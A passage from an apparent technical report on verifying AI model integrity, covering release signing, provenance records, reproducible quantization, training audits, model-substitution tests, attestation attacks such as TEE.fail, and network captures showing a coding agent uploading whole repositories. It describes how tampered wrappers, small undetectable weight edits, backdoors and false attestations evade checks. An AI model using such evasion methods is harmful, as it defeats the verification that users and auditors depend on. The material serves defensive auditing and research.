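The exact success rates deserve some caution. Arif and colleagues attribute the failures to how programs displayed, read or filtered the answers, but a signature check on the weights does none of these things, so it is unclear why it would have reduced the rate. The attack also needs a secret key on the computer that runs the application, which makes it harder to use against strangers. A simpler change to the wrapper wouldn't need the key, though a reviewer might spot it more easily. A signature on the weights would not detect either attack.

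Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole release, and checking all of it before use, prevents the attack. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound if the user accepts only the original publisher's signature, because any change to the wrapper or the settings would change a hash in the manifest. In their scenario, however, the attacker re-uploads someone else's model with altered files. The attacker could sign the entire altered release under another name, and a user who accepted any signer would still be exposed.

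A signature in the OpenSSF format can cover every file in the release folder, including a chat template. The publisher's signature can't cover a wrapper added by the company running the model, so that company has to sign the wrapper itself. Arif and colleagues also built a tool that compares the wrapper with an approved hash each time the model runs and logs the result. In their test, it blocked the altered wrapper and added less than 0.5% to the response time. The tool can't detect a wrapper that was already malicious when it was approved.

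### Records of how a model was made

A signature shows who vouched for a file, but not how it was made. Provenance records provide some of that history. Under SLSA, a set of rules for software, the service that builds a program records which source code and process it used. At SLSA's lowest level, this record only has to exist. Higher levels require the build service to sign the record and prevent the program being built from forging it.

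Such a record could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, but only to users who rejected any version without one. It would not have exposed the malicious version of elementary-data, which came from the project's own release process.

Models have a more complicated history than most software. Spoczynski and Melara note that one company may supply the data, another train the original model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth compress it. A signature on the final file identifies only the last company, and the original maker's signature does not cover a quantized copy. Each company would have to sign a record listing the files it received and produced. A user could then trace the final file back to the original model and see where a record is missing.

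A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For an AI model, the list can include the model it was derived from, the datasets, the software libraries and their licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, also have fields for models and datasets. These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned documents, a company can search its lists for every model trained on that dataset. Without these lists, the company has to rely on names and descriptions, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they traced models derived from flagged ones.

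But a publisher can omit items from the list or enter false information. Gan and Ghodsi make the same criticism of the descriptions on Hugging Face, which may say how a model was made but offer no certain way to confirm it. Signing the list would show who made it and prevent others from changing it, but the information could still be false.

Sentry can check one important entry, the training data. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the data, but training programs usually shuffle the examples and may mix data from several providers. Sentry therefore hashes each example separately and adds up the results, subtracting a fixed limit whenever a sum reaches it. With hashes of 7, 12 and 5 (real ones are far longer) and a limit of 16, the total is 24 − 16 = 8 in any order. Sentry keeps a separate total for each provider and, after reading all the data, compares each total with the one that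 provider signed.

In a test with 50,000 small images, this check took 13% of the time needed to prepare the data on a graphics processor, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. The check lets the company training the model confirm that it received the right data, but outsiders still have to trust the company's account of what it did with that data. Atlas, a research system for recording a model's history, addresses this by running its record-collecting program inside protected hardware, which makes it harder for the company to falsify the records.

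## Rebuild tests: can an outsider reproduce the published file?

An outsider can test a provenance record by repeating the process it describes. If the stated inputs produce the published file again, byte for byte, nobody added anything else during the process. A process that allows this test is called a reproducible build.

### How Debian rebuilds its packages

Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, distributes tens of thousands of packages as ready-to-run files. Their source code is public, but most users don't compile it themselves and rely on Debian's build machines instead. An attacker who controlled such a machine could add malware during the build, leaving the source code clean, and the package would still carry a valid signature. But anyone who compiled the same source elsewhere would get a different file. Comparing a rebuilt file with the published one could also have exposed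 the compromised Ultralytics releases of December 2024, because the attacker in that case tampered with the build.

The comparison works only if untampered builds of the same source code produce identical files, and many programs used to fail this test for trivial reasons. For example, if a program stores its build time, two builds a minute apart produce different files. Developers have removed many causes of such differences. Debian also records the conditions of each build, such as the compiler version, so that others can recreate them.

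The Reproducible Builds project continuously builds Debian's packages under deliberately varied conditions. In one count for Debian's forky release, 36,285 of 37,679 packages (96.3%) were reproducible on the most common type of PC processor. Another 2.0% produced files that differed between builds, and most of the rest failed to build.

A developer on a Debian mailing list (2026) calls this a stress test and says it matters less to users than a test that recreates the recorded build conditions and tries to reproduce the packages Debian ships. It's FOSS reports that 98.29% of the processor-independent packages in forky, the version Debian is preparing for release, can be reproduced, with 414 failures. *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* (Borisov, 2026) reports that packages that fail can no longer enter forky. Developers can ask for exceptions.

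### No complete record among 198 popular models

Liu and Tsai asked whether outsiders could check quantized models in the same way. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For one file from each of the remaining 198, they looked for the full-precision weights, any calibration statistics, the version of the conversion software and its build environment (compiler, processor type and settings).

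None of the 198 repositories provided all four. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a file's metadata alone could not have supplied them. The researchers also searched the repositories' description pages. Nineteen pages named the llama.cpp release the publisher had used, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting that later proved important.

The inputs were easier to find. For 148 repositories (75%), both the full-precision weights and any calibration statistics were public. This figure is somewhat generous because a fine-tuned model could qualify with its parent model's weights. If the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights, 111 (56%) qualified.

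The result of 0 out of 198 therefore measures how well publishers document their conversions, not how many files an outsider could reproduce. An outsider can guess the missing settings and try again. A match would confirm the guess, because wrong settings are extremely unlikely to produce the same billions of bytes.

### Seven of eight files reproduced

Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository contained the full-precision weights, the calibration statistics, a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file, and its page named the llama.cpp release. They reproduced only one of the eight quantized files by following the page alone.

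The researchers then supplied two settings that the pages omitted: the number of bits for each tensor and a compiler setting that affects rounding. The publisher had labelled the newer models Q4_K_M, the name of a standard mixture of bit widths in llama.cpp, but he had used a different mixture. The researchers could copy that mixture from the header of the published file.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Apple computers.

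| Model | 4-bit, x86 | 4-bit, arm64 | 8-bit, x86 | 8-bit, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Match | Match | Match | One tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Match | Match | Match | One tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No match | No match | Match | Match |

The two near misses on arm64 are harmless. Each differing tensor contains blocks of zeros, for which the two processor types store different codes with the same meaning. The rebuild of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file is a real failure. Its publisher used an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the exact processor of the machine that compiles it. The best of the six configurations the researchers tried matched 170 of the 339 tensors.

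The missing mixture of bit widths also explained a mismatch in a model from IBM's Granite family. On x86, 263 of its 363 tensors matched at first, and all 363 matched once the researchers copied the mixture. But this file came from the same publisher, so the trial provides little evidence about publishers who disclose less.

A match also covers only part of the file. The researchers compared only the weights, because the conversion software writes local folder names into the metadata. The comparison therefore leaves out the chat template, which a user has to check separately against the model maker's version.

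An outsider also has to place some trust in the calibration statistics. The researchers tried to recompute them for the smallest model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of 335 tensors. An outsider therefore needs the publisher's own statistics file to reproduce the published file, and a rebuild can't show whether a dishonest publisher chose the statistics to steer the rounding.

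The step before quantization was easier to check. For another Qwen model, the researchers converted the maker's original weights to a 16-bit GGUF file and got exactly the file that bartowski had published. If the quantization step is also reproducible, a user can trace a 4-bit copy back to the model maker without trusting the volunteer who converted it.

### Why honest conversions differ

The rounding setting concerns calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors can do both operations at once and round only the final result. Others round the product first and then round again after the addition. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

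- in two steps: 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01
- in one step: 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088

Real programs keep more digits, so the difference is usually tiny, but quantization can amplify it. For each block of weights, the converting software tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks. That changes the stored scale and may change some of the 4-bit codes.

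Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four ways on an arm64 and an x86 computer. With the default settings, three of the four pairs of files differed. They differed because the arm64 compiler had combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, while the x86 compiler had kept them separate. The 8-bit pair matched because 8-bit quantization doesn't involve a search for the best scale. When they turned off the combined operation on both computers, all four pairs matched.

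This setting had almost no effect on quality. The model's perplexity on a standard collection of text was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a rise of 0.06% that could be due to chance. The researchers measured this for only one small model and one 4-bit type. A contributor to llama.cpp had already proposed making the setting the default, but as of September 2026 the project had not adopted the change.

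Liu and Tsai recommend that converters sign a list of their inputs and settings, including the hash of the calibration statistics. Independent rebuilders could then publish their results in a public log, and ordinary users would only have to look up whether a file matched.

### What can hide among the differences

As long as honest rebuilds differ from one another, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A checker could try to distinguish tampering from honest variation by the size of the changes. In one comparison, honest builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very little. Changing a 4-bit code by a single step typically moved a weight about 20 times as far, so a statistical test could detect many such changes.

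But a checker who doesn't know which build environment was used has to accept differences as large as any honest build might cause. In Liu and Tsai's tests, this tolerance allowed single-step changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about two million in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

An attacker may need far fewer. The researchers changed only the numbers that represent one word, and kept every change too small for the test to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They therefore recommend exact matching, which exposes any change.

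Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original weights, because an honest rebuild also reproduces any backdoor that the published file inherited from them or that quantization activated.

### Checking a sample or the whole file

A checker could save work by rebuilding only randomly chosen parts of a file. Suppose a file has 1,000 parts that someone can check independently, and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on an intact part:

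- chance that 300 checks all land on intact parts: 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%
- chance of finding at least one altered part: 100% − 4.9%, or about 95%

This calculation assumes the checker may pick the same part twice. Without repeats, 258 checks are enough. But if the attacker alters only one part, the checker has to examine 950 of the 1,000 for the same 95% chance of finding it.

When only a small share of the parts has been altered, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered part is roughly three times the total number of parts divided by the number altered. Liu and Tsai apply this to a model with seven billion weights, which has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, about 810,000 checks would be enough.

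Comparing the hash of a complete rebuild with that of the published file detects one altered part as reliably as 500, provided that honest rebuilds are known to produce identical files. For quantization, this is usually a better choice than checking samples, because one ordinary computer can rebuild the whole file. Repeating the training of a large model takes far more computing power, so outsiders may be able to check only samples of it.

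### Why retraining gives a different model

Some developers publish more than weights. The research institute Ai2 releases its OLMo models with their training data and recipe, so an outsider with enough computers could train a similar model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains why that model would still not be identical to the published one.

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and different types of processor combine the parts in different orders. Processors may also draw different random numbers from the same seed, the number that starts a random sequence. With ordinary training software, even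 the number of processors can change the order of the training examples.

Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by retraining a one-billion-weight model twice with the original code, data, seed and starting weights. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and tested them on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests.

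For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely the two agreed on which jailbreaks worked, where 1 means perfect correlation:

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.985 |
| The same seed, data and code, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data and code, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating a run with the same seed gave models that agreed only slightly more than models trained with different seeds. The two new runs used the same type of hardware, so moving to another machine can't explain the whole difference. If an outsider retrained an OLMo model in the ordinary way and got different weights, or even somewhat different behaviour, that would not be evidence of tampering.

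Some training software has a deterministic mode that forces calculations into a fixed order. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning was repeatable with this mode but not with a fixed seed alone, and that the mode added no overhead for the small models involved. But the mode normally guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, and few outsiders have access to the hardware used to train a large model.

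### Replaying a training run step by step

Researchers have made training reproducible across different processors, at first only for small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) obtained identical results on three types of graphics card. They calculated with extra precision and then rounded, and the trainer shared rounding decisions with the auditor. Their largest model had 117 million weights.

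The company Gensyn has since trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 graphics processors. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn replaced the usual calculations with versions that add and round in the same order on every supported machine. They also kept the training data in the same order regardless of the number of processors. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every training step and a copy of the weights after every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on a single computer, even one without an Nvidia card, and compare the result with the published hash.

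The company claims that this "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". That is true only if auditors replay all 80,957 steps, because an attacker could use undisclosed data in just one. An ordinary step processes 4.7 million tokens, more than ten times the number in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. It is uncertain whether a backdoor learned in one step would survive the rest of training. But to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered step, auditors would have to replay about 76,900 steps. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to share the work.

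Auditors also rely on Gensyn's proprietary calculation library. Even if the published data contains poisoned documents, every step will replay correctly. But anyone can search that data, which is an advantage over an ordinary open-weight model.

Training in this way took about five times as long as with well-optimised ordinary software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scored lower on most benchmarks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". Open-1B supports that view, but the makers of much larger models are unlikely to accept training that takes five times as long.

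### Audits that don't need an exact match

Other schemes allow for the rounding differences that occur even in honest training. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor repeats individual training steps and raises an alarm if the resulting weights differ by more than they normally would between honest runs. The scheme is meant to catch a trainer who plants a backdoor.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed a similar check for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients, the numbers that tell the training software how to adjust each weight. The process has four steps:

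1. Before the job starts, the customer or a third party runs part of the training on different processors and measures how much honest gradients vary.
2. The provider does the training and commits to a record of it that it can't change later.
3. Auditors choose random intervals and replay them.
4. They reject the work if the gradients differ by more than the measured limit.

Every attack failed in the researchers' tests, including one designed to stay within the limit. The check added 14.3% to the computation and wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest work. But it can detect only changes that show up in the gradients. As with quantization, tolerating honest differences may also let small dishonest ones through, and a better attack than those tested might still succeed.

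In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer produce the evidence during training. Their program records a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights at each step, and replays randomly chosen steps. The resulting certificate lets an outsider check whether the trainer used a particular text, such as the answers to a benchmark. For a model with two billion weights, the program increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

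The weak point is that the program runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma deliberately made its code hard to analyse, and they assume this prevents the trainer from extracting the program's secret keys or imitating it. But a dishonest trainer has full control of the machine and plenty of time to try. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes a stronger cryptographic safeguard, which they left out of the practical version to make it faster.

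Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem. They can show that a calculation is correct without revealing private inputs such as the weights, and nobody has to trust the computer that performed it. But Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for most training. They cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Open-1B.

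*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the work by proving only that a hidden set of weights achieves a stated score at predicting texts chosen by the auditor. The trainer has to commit to the weights before seeing the texts, so it can't tailor the model to them. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights, so a model with a backdoor could also pass.

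## Remote tests: is the served model the one that was promised?

A rebuild test requires the model's files, but a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, so she can't check a hash or a signature. The provider can save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than it advertises.

A test that finds a difference doesn't prove fraud, because providers also make mistakes when serving models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some English prompts received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests by Moonshot AI, the maker of the open model Kimi K2. At some companies hosting the model, its tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

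### Comparing two sets of answers

If a model's weights are public, the customer can run them on a machine she trusts and compare the answers with the provider's. One answer from each is not enough, because language models normally choose each token partly at random and two honest copies will word things differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once to find out whether both sets could come from the same probability distribution:

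1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to the reference model.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. She averages these counts separately for pairs of reference answers, pairs of service answers and mixed pairs.
4. She adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.
5. She shuffles the answers randomly between the two sets and repeats the calculation many times. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, she concludes that the distributions differ.

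Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a mixed pair at 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal, so the result would be close to zero. Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few customers would mind that difference.

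Many services return text instead of tokens, so the researchers also tried comparing characters, which reduced the test's statistical power. It still caught every substitution of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B in only 75% of trials. A dishonest provider would be most likely to make this kind of swap, because the smaller model is cheaper to run and produces similar text.

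Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, in the summer of 2024. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four Llama models. Eleven matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit weights. All four of Perplexity's failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference answers, which could result from a different sampling setting. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

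Each audit cost less than a dollar, so customers could afford to repeat it. The results are now mainly of historical interest because providers often change their software and the models they offer.

### What newer audits found

Recent audits have focused on resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the makers don't offer it. They identified 17 of these services in the code for 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three popular services.

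Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Another three deviated substantially from the official service. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the model sold under that name scored about 37% at all three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a substitution, not proof. They do not claim to know the operators' intentions, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. The low scores matter whatever their cause, because researchers who used one of these endpoints may report findings about a model they never tested.

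*KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the limits of what a model knows. The fingerprint flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, mostly endpoints advertised as serving expensive proprietary models. Zhang and colleagues found a higher share, but the two audits tested different services with different methods, so the difference isn't evidence that resellers have become more honest.

A provider could also reduce the risk of discovery by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor then needs:

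requests = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers looks suspicious, and δ is the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor is willing to accept. Suppose the provider substitutes 10% of requests, a fifth of the substitute's answers look suspicious (an assumed value), and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it:

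- ln(1/0.05) = 3.0
- ε × q = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- requests needed: 3.0 ÷ 0.02 = 150

The promised model's answers sometimes look suspicious too, so an audit needs more requests in practice. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, while keeping false alarms within its limit on 26 endpoints that served the promised model.

Quantization is harder to detect than the substitution of a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* concludes that detection depends on the model and the questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that similar models can behave so much alike that writing style is unreliable evidence of which one is running. Like benchmarks, these tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

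### Why identical prompts get different answers

Auditing would be simpler if an honest service always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In theory, a customer can arrange this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. The model then always chooses the most probable token.

In practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000, up to Feynman's place of birth, which the model gave as "Queens, New York" 992 times and "New York City" eight times.

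A customer's answer depends partly on how busy the server is, because the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the processor divides up long sums and therefore, as in training, how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one comes out ahead, and all the text after it may then differ. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the graphics processor, whose units may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results.

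The company fixed this by rewriting the affected calculations so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order. For example, the usual software might divide 1,000 stored values into four groups of 250 at one moment and a different number of groups the next. The new version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last group. With this change, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical.

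The fix makes the server slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Other customers may also have to wait, because a single request that requires the fix can cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

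Running a model deterministically may soon slow it down less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values that make the calculation depend on the batch and otherwise keeps the fast software. In the developers' own measurements, with the system tuned for each level of load, response times per token were 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

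The existing modes are also less reliable than their developers' tests suggested. LMSYS got identical answers in every test of SGLang's mode, but *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in that mode and the equivalent one in vLLM, another popular program. The results are compatible because *Vosti* varied more of the server's settings and compared the model's raw scores for each token bit by bit, and a tiny difference in the scores often leaves the text unchanged.

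### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

If a server were fully deterministic, a customer with the same hardware and software could repeat a request and expect an identical output. Few customers have the same equipment as their provider, so Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates small numerical differences.

The check relies on the way most serving programs choose tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, the program adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again. The check works as follows:

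1. The customer and the provider agree on the model, its settings and a seed.
2. The provider generates the answer.
3. The customer, or an auditor she trusts, runs the prompt and the finished answer through a reference copy of the model. This is often three to five times as fast as writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. At each position, the auditor adds the same random numbers to her own scores and finds the winning token. She subtracts the total of the provider's token from that of the winner.
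5. She averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest servers.

If the provider chose the token with the highest total in the auditor's copy, the gap is zero. If the auditor's totals are 9.1 for "Queens" and 9.0 for "New", and the provider wrote "New", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. Frequent gaps of 2 or 3 would point to a different model or different settings.

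More than 98% of the tokens from honest servers matched exactly. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and measured how well the check separated the altered service from honest ones. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
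| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.9776 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 0.8317 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The check was poor at detecting the temperature change because the honest servers used different graphics cards, whose results already varied. When the auditor used the same equipment as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

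The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures only how probable the provider's tokens are on average. In tests, a 4-bit model passed this simpler check after its temperature was adjusted to make the average right, but it still failed the check that uses the seed.

A provider willing to do more can also send a compressed sample of the model's internal values with each answer. These samples revealed 4-bit quantization after two tokens, without a shared seed. But they show only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so a provider could attach genuine values to text from another source.

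Both checks require the weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. The token check also requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose how it chooses tokens. Choosing tokens at temperature zero requires no random numbers, so anyone can test an open model without the provider's help. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the promised model only for requests at temperature zero.

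Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using 2,000 prompts. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference, so their weights may still have been as promised.

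Zero-knowledge proofs would give much stronger assurance, but they are too slow to check a served model, as they are for most training. One system cited by the same researchers needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about nine days to prove.

### Attestation by the processor

A provider can instead let the customer check the machine. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software running there:

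1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret key and vouches for it.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The customer's device asks for proof and sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with its key.
5. The device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value. If they match, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the measured software can read it.

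Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to servers whose measurements appear there. Outside researchers can download and inspect the software.

Attestation works for closed models because the customer doesn't need the weights. But it covers the weights only if the measured software checks their hash before loading them. A match with the published software's hash also doesn't show that the software is trustworthy.

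### The attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers demonstrated three physical attacks on this kind of hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4, while TEE.fail also works on the current type, DDR5. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail in October and said they had extracted keys even from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

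The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and records the data that passes through. The processor encrypts this data but always turns the same content into the same encrypted text, so the attacker can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out the secret key that signs attestations. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies this repetition in the encryption as the root cause of all three attacks.

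Whoever has that key can sign any measurement. A provider could run a cheap model on an ordinary machine and send customers a valid attestation for the expensive one. The attack also affects Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which depend on the Intel or AMD processor beside them. According to SecurityWeek, attackers could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without any of the protections that the attestation is meant to prove.

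Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a cheap, simple attack that takes three minutes. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which a remote hacker is unlikely to have but a provider already has. Attestation is therefore weakest against the provider, the party that a customer worried about model substitution most wants to check.

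Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to release a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of these protections. The researchers did not test Apple's chips, so their results don't show whether Private Cloud Compute has the same weakness.

### What the customer has to trust

| Method | What the customer needs | What she has to trust | Main weakness |
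|---|---|---|---|
| Equality testing | Reference weights and a few hundred answers | Her copy of the weights | Weak against small changes and similar models |
| Replay with a shared seed | Reference weights, the seed and the sampling method | Her copy of the weights, and the provider's cooperation | Cannot test closed models |
| Exact repetition | The weights, the same hardware and a deterministic server | Her copy of the weights, and the provider's cooperation | Slower, and current modes still produce mismatches |
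| Hardware attestation | A published measurement | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the server | Stolen keys allow false attestations |

For open models, a customer can start with an equality test, which doesn't require the provider's cooperation, and ask for a shared seed if the result is suspicious.

Customers of closed models have fewer options. They can compare a reseller with the maker's official service, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they have no independent reference for the official service itself. Gao and colleagues suggest saving a set of its answers and testing later answers against them. This can reveal that the model has changed since then, but not whether it was originally the promised one.

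## Network captures: undisclosed uploads and telemetry

Customers can't see what happens on a provider's server, but they can check what their own computers send to it. Coding agents are worth checking because they can read every file in a project and often stay connected to a hosted model while they work. Many programs also send telemetry, which is data about their use, users or environment. In 2026 developers discovered that several coding tools sent more data than users had reason to expect.

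### How to record what a program sends

Most programs encrypt their internet traffic, so a plain recording shows little more than which addresses a program contacted and how many bytes it sent. To read the contents, an investigator can put a proxy between the program and the internet:

1. She installs a proxy such as mitmproxy, a free program that forwards traffic and keeps a copy. She also tells her computer to trust the proxy's certificate. The program she is testing then encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts and records it before encrypting it again for the real destination.
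2. She creates a test project with a unique, invented phrase in each file. Security researchers call such a file a canary. If the phrase appears in the recorded traffic, she knows which file it came from.
3. She gives the program a simple task and adds up the bytes it sends to each address.
4. She changes one privacy setting and repeats the task.

A proxy misses any traffic that bypasses it. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye tested seven coding agents in summer 2025 and found that parts of some tools ignored the computer's proxy settings. Pye therefore ran each agent in a closed environment whose only route to the internet was through the proxy.

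If a program refuses a proxy's certificate, an investigator can instead record the data inside the program, before it is encrypted. Zechner (2025) did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by replacing the function it used for web requests with one that saved each request to a file before sending it. He found that Claude Code's own conversation log left out the system prompt and the requests to a smaller model. His method records only the requests that pass through the replaced function.

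### Grok Build: 192 KB to the model, 5 GiB to storage

In July 2026 a pseudonymous researcher used a proxy to examine version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes two streams of data. One sent the model the files that the agent had read. Any agent with a hosted model has to send some code this way, but Grok Build also sent a file of invented passwords unredacted and put a copy in an archive meant for storage.

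The other stream carried whole repositories. Most developers manage their projects with Git, a program that records every change, so a repository contains old versions of the code as well as the current one. To measure this stream, cereblab gave Grok Build a 12 GB repository of random data that the agent had no need to read:

- sent to the model: 196,705 bytes (192 KB), in five requests
- sent to the storage service: 5,476,083,317 bytes (5.10 GiB), in 73 large pieces
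- ratio: 5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705, or about 27,800

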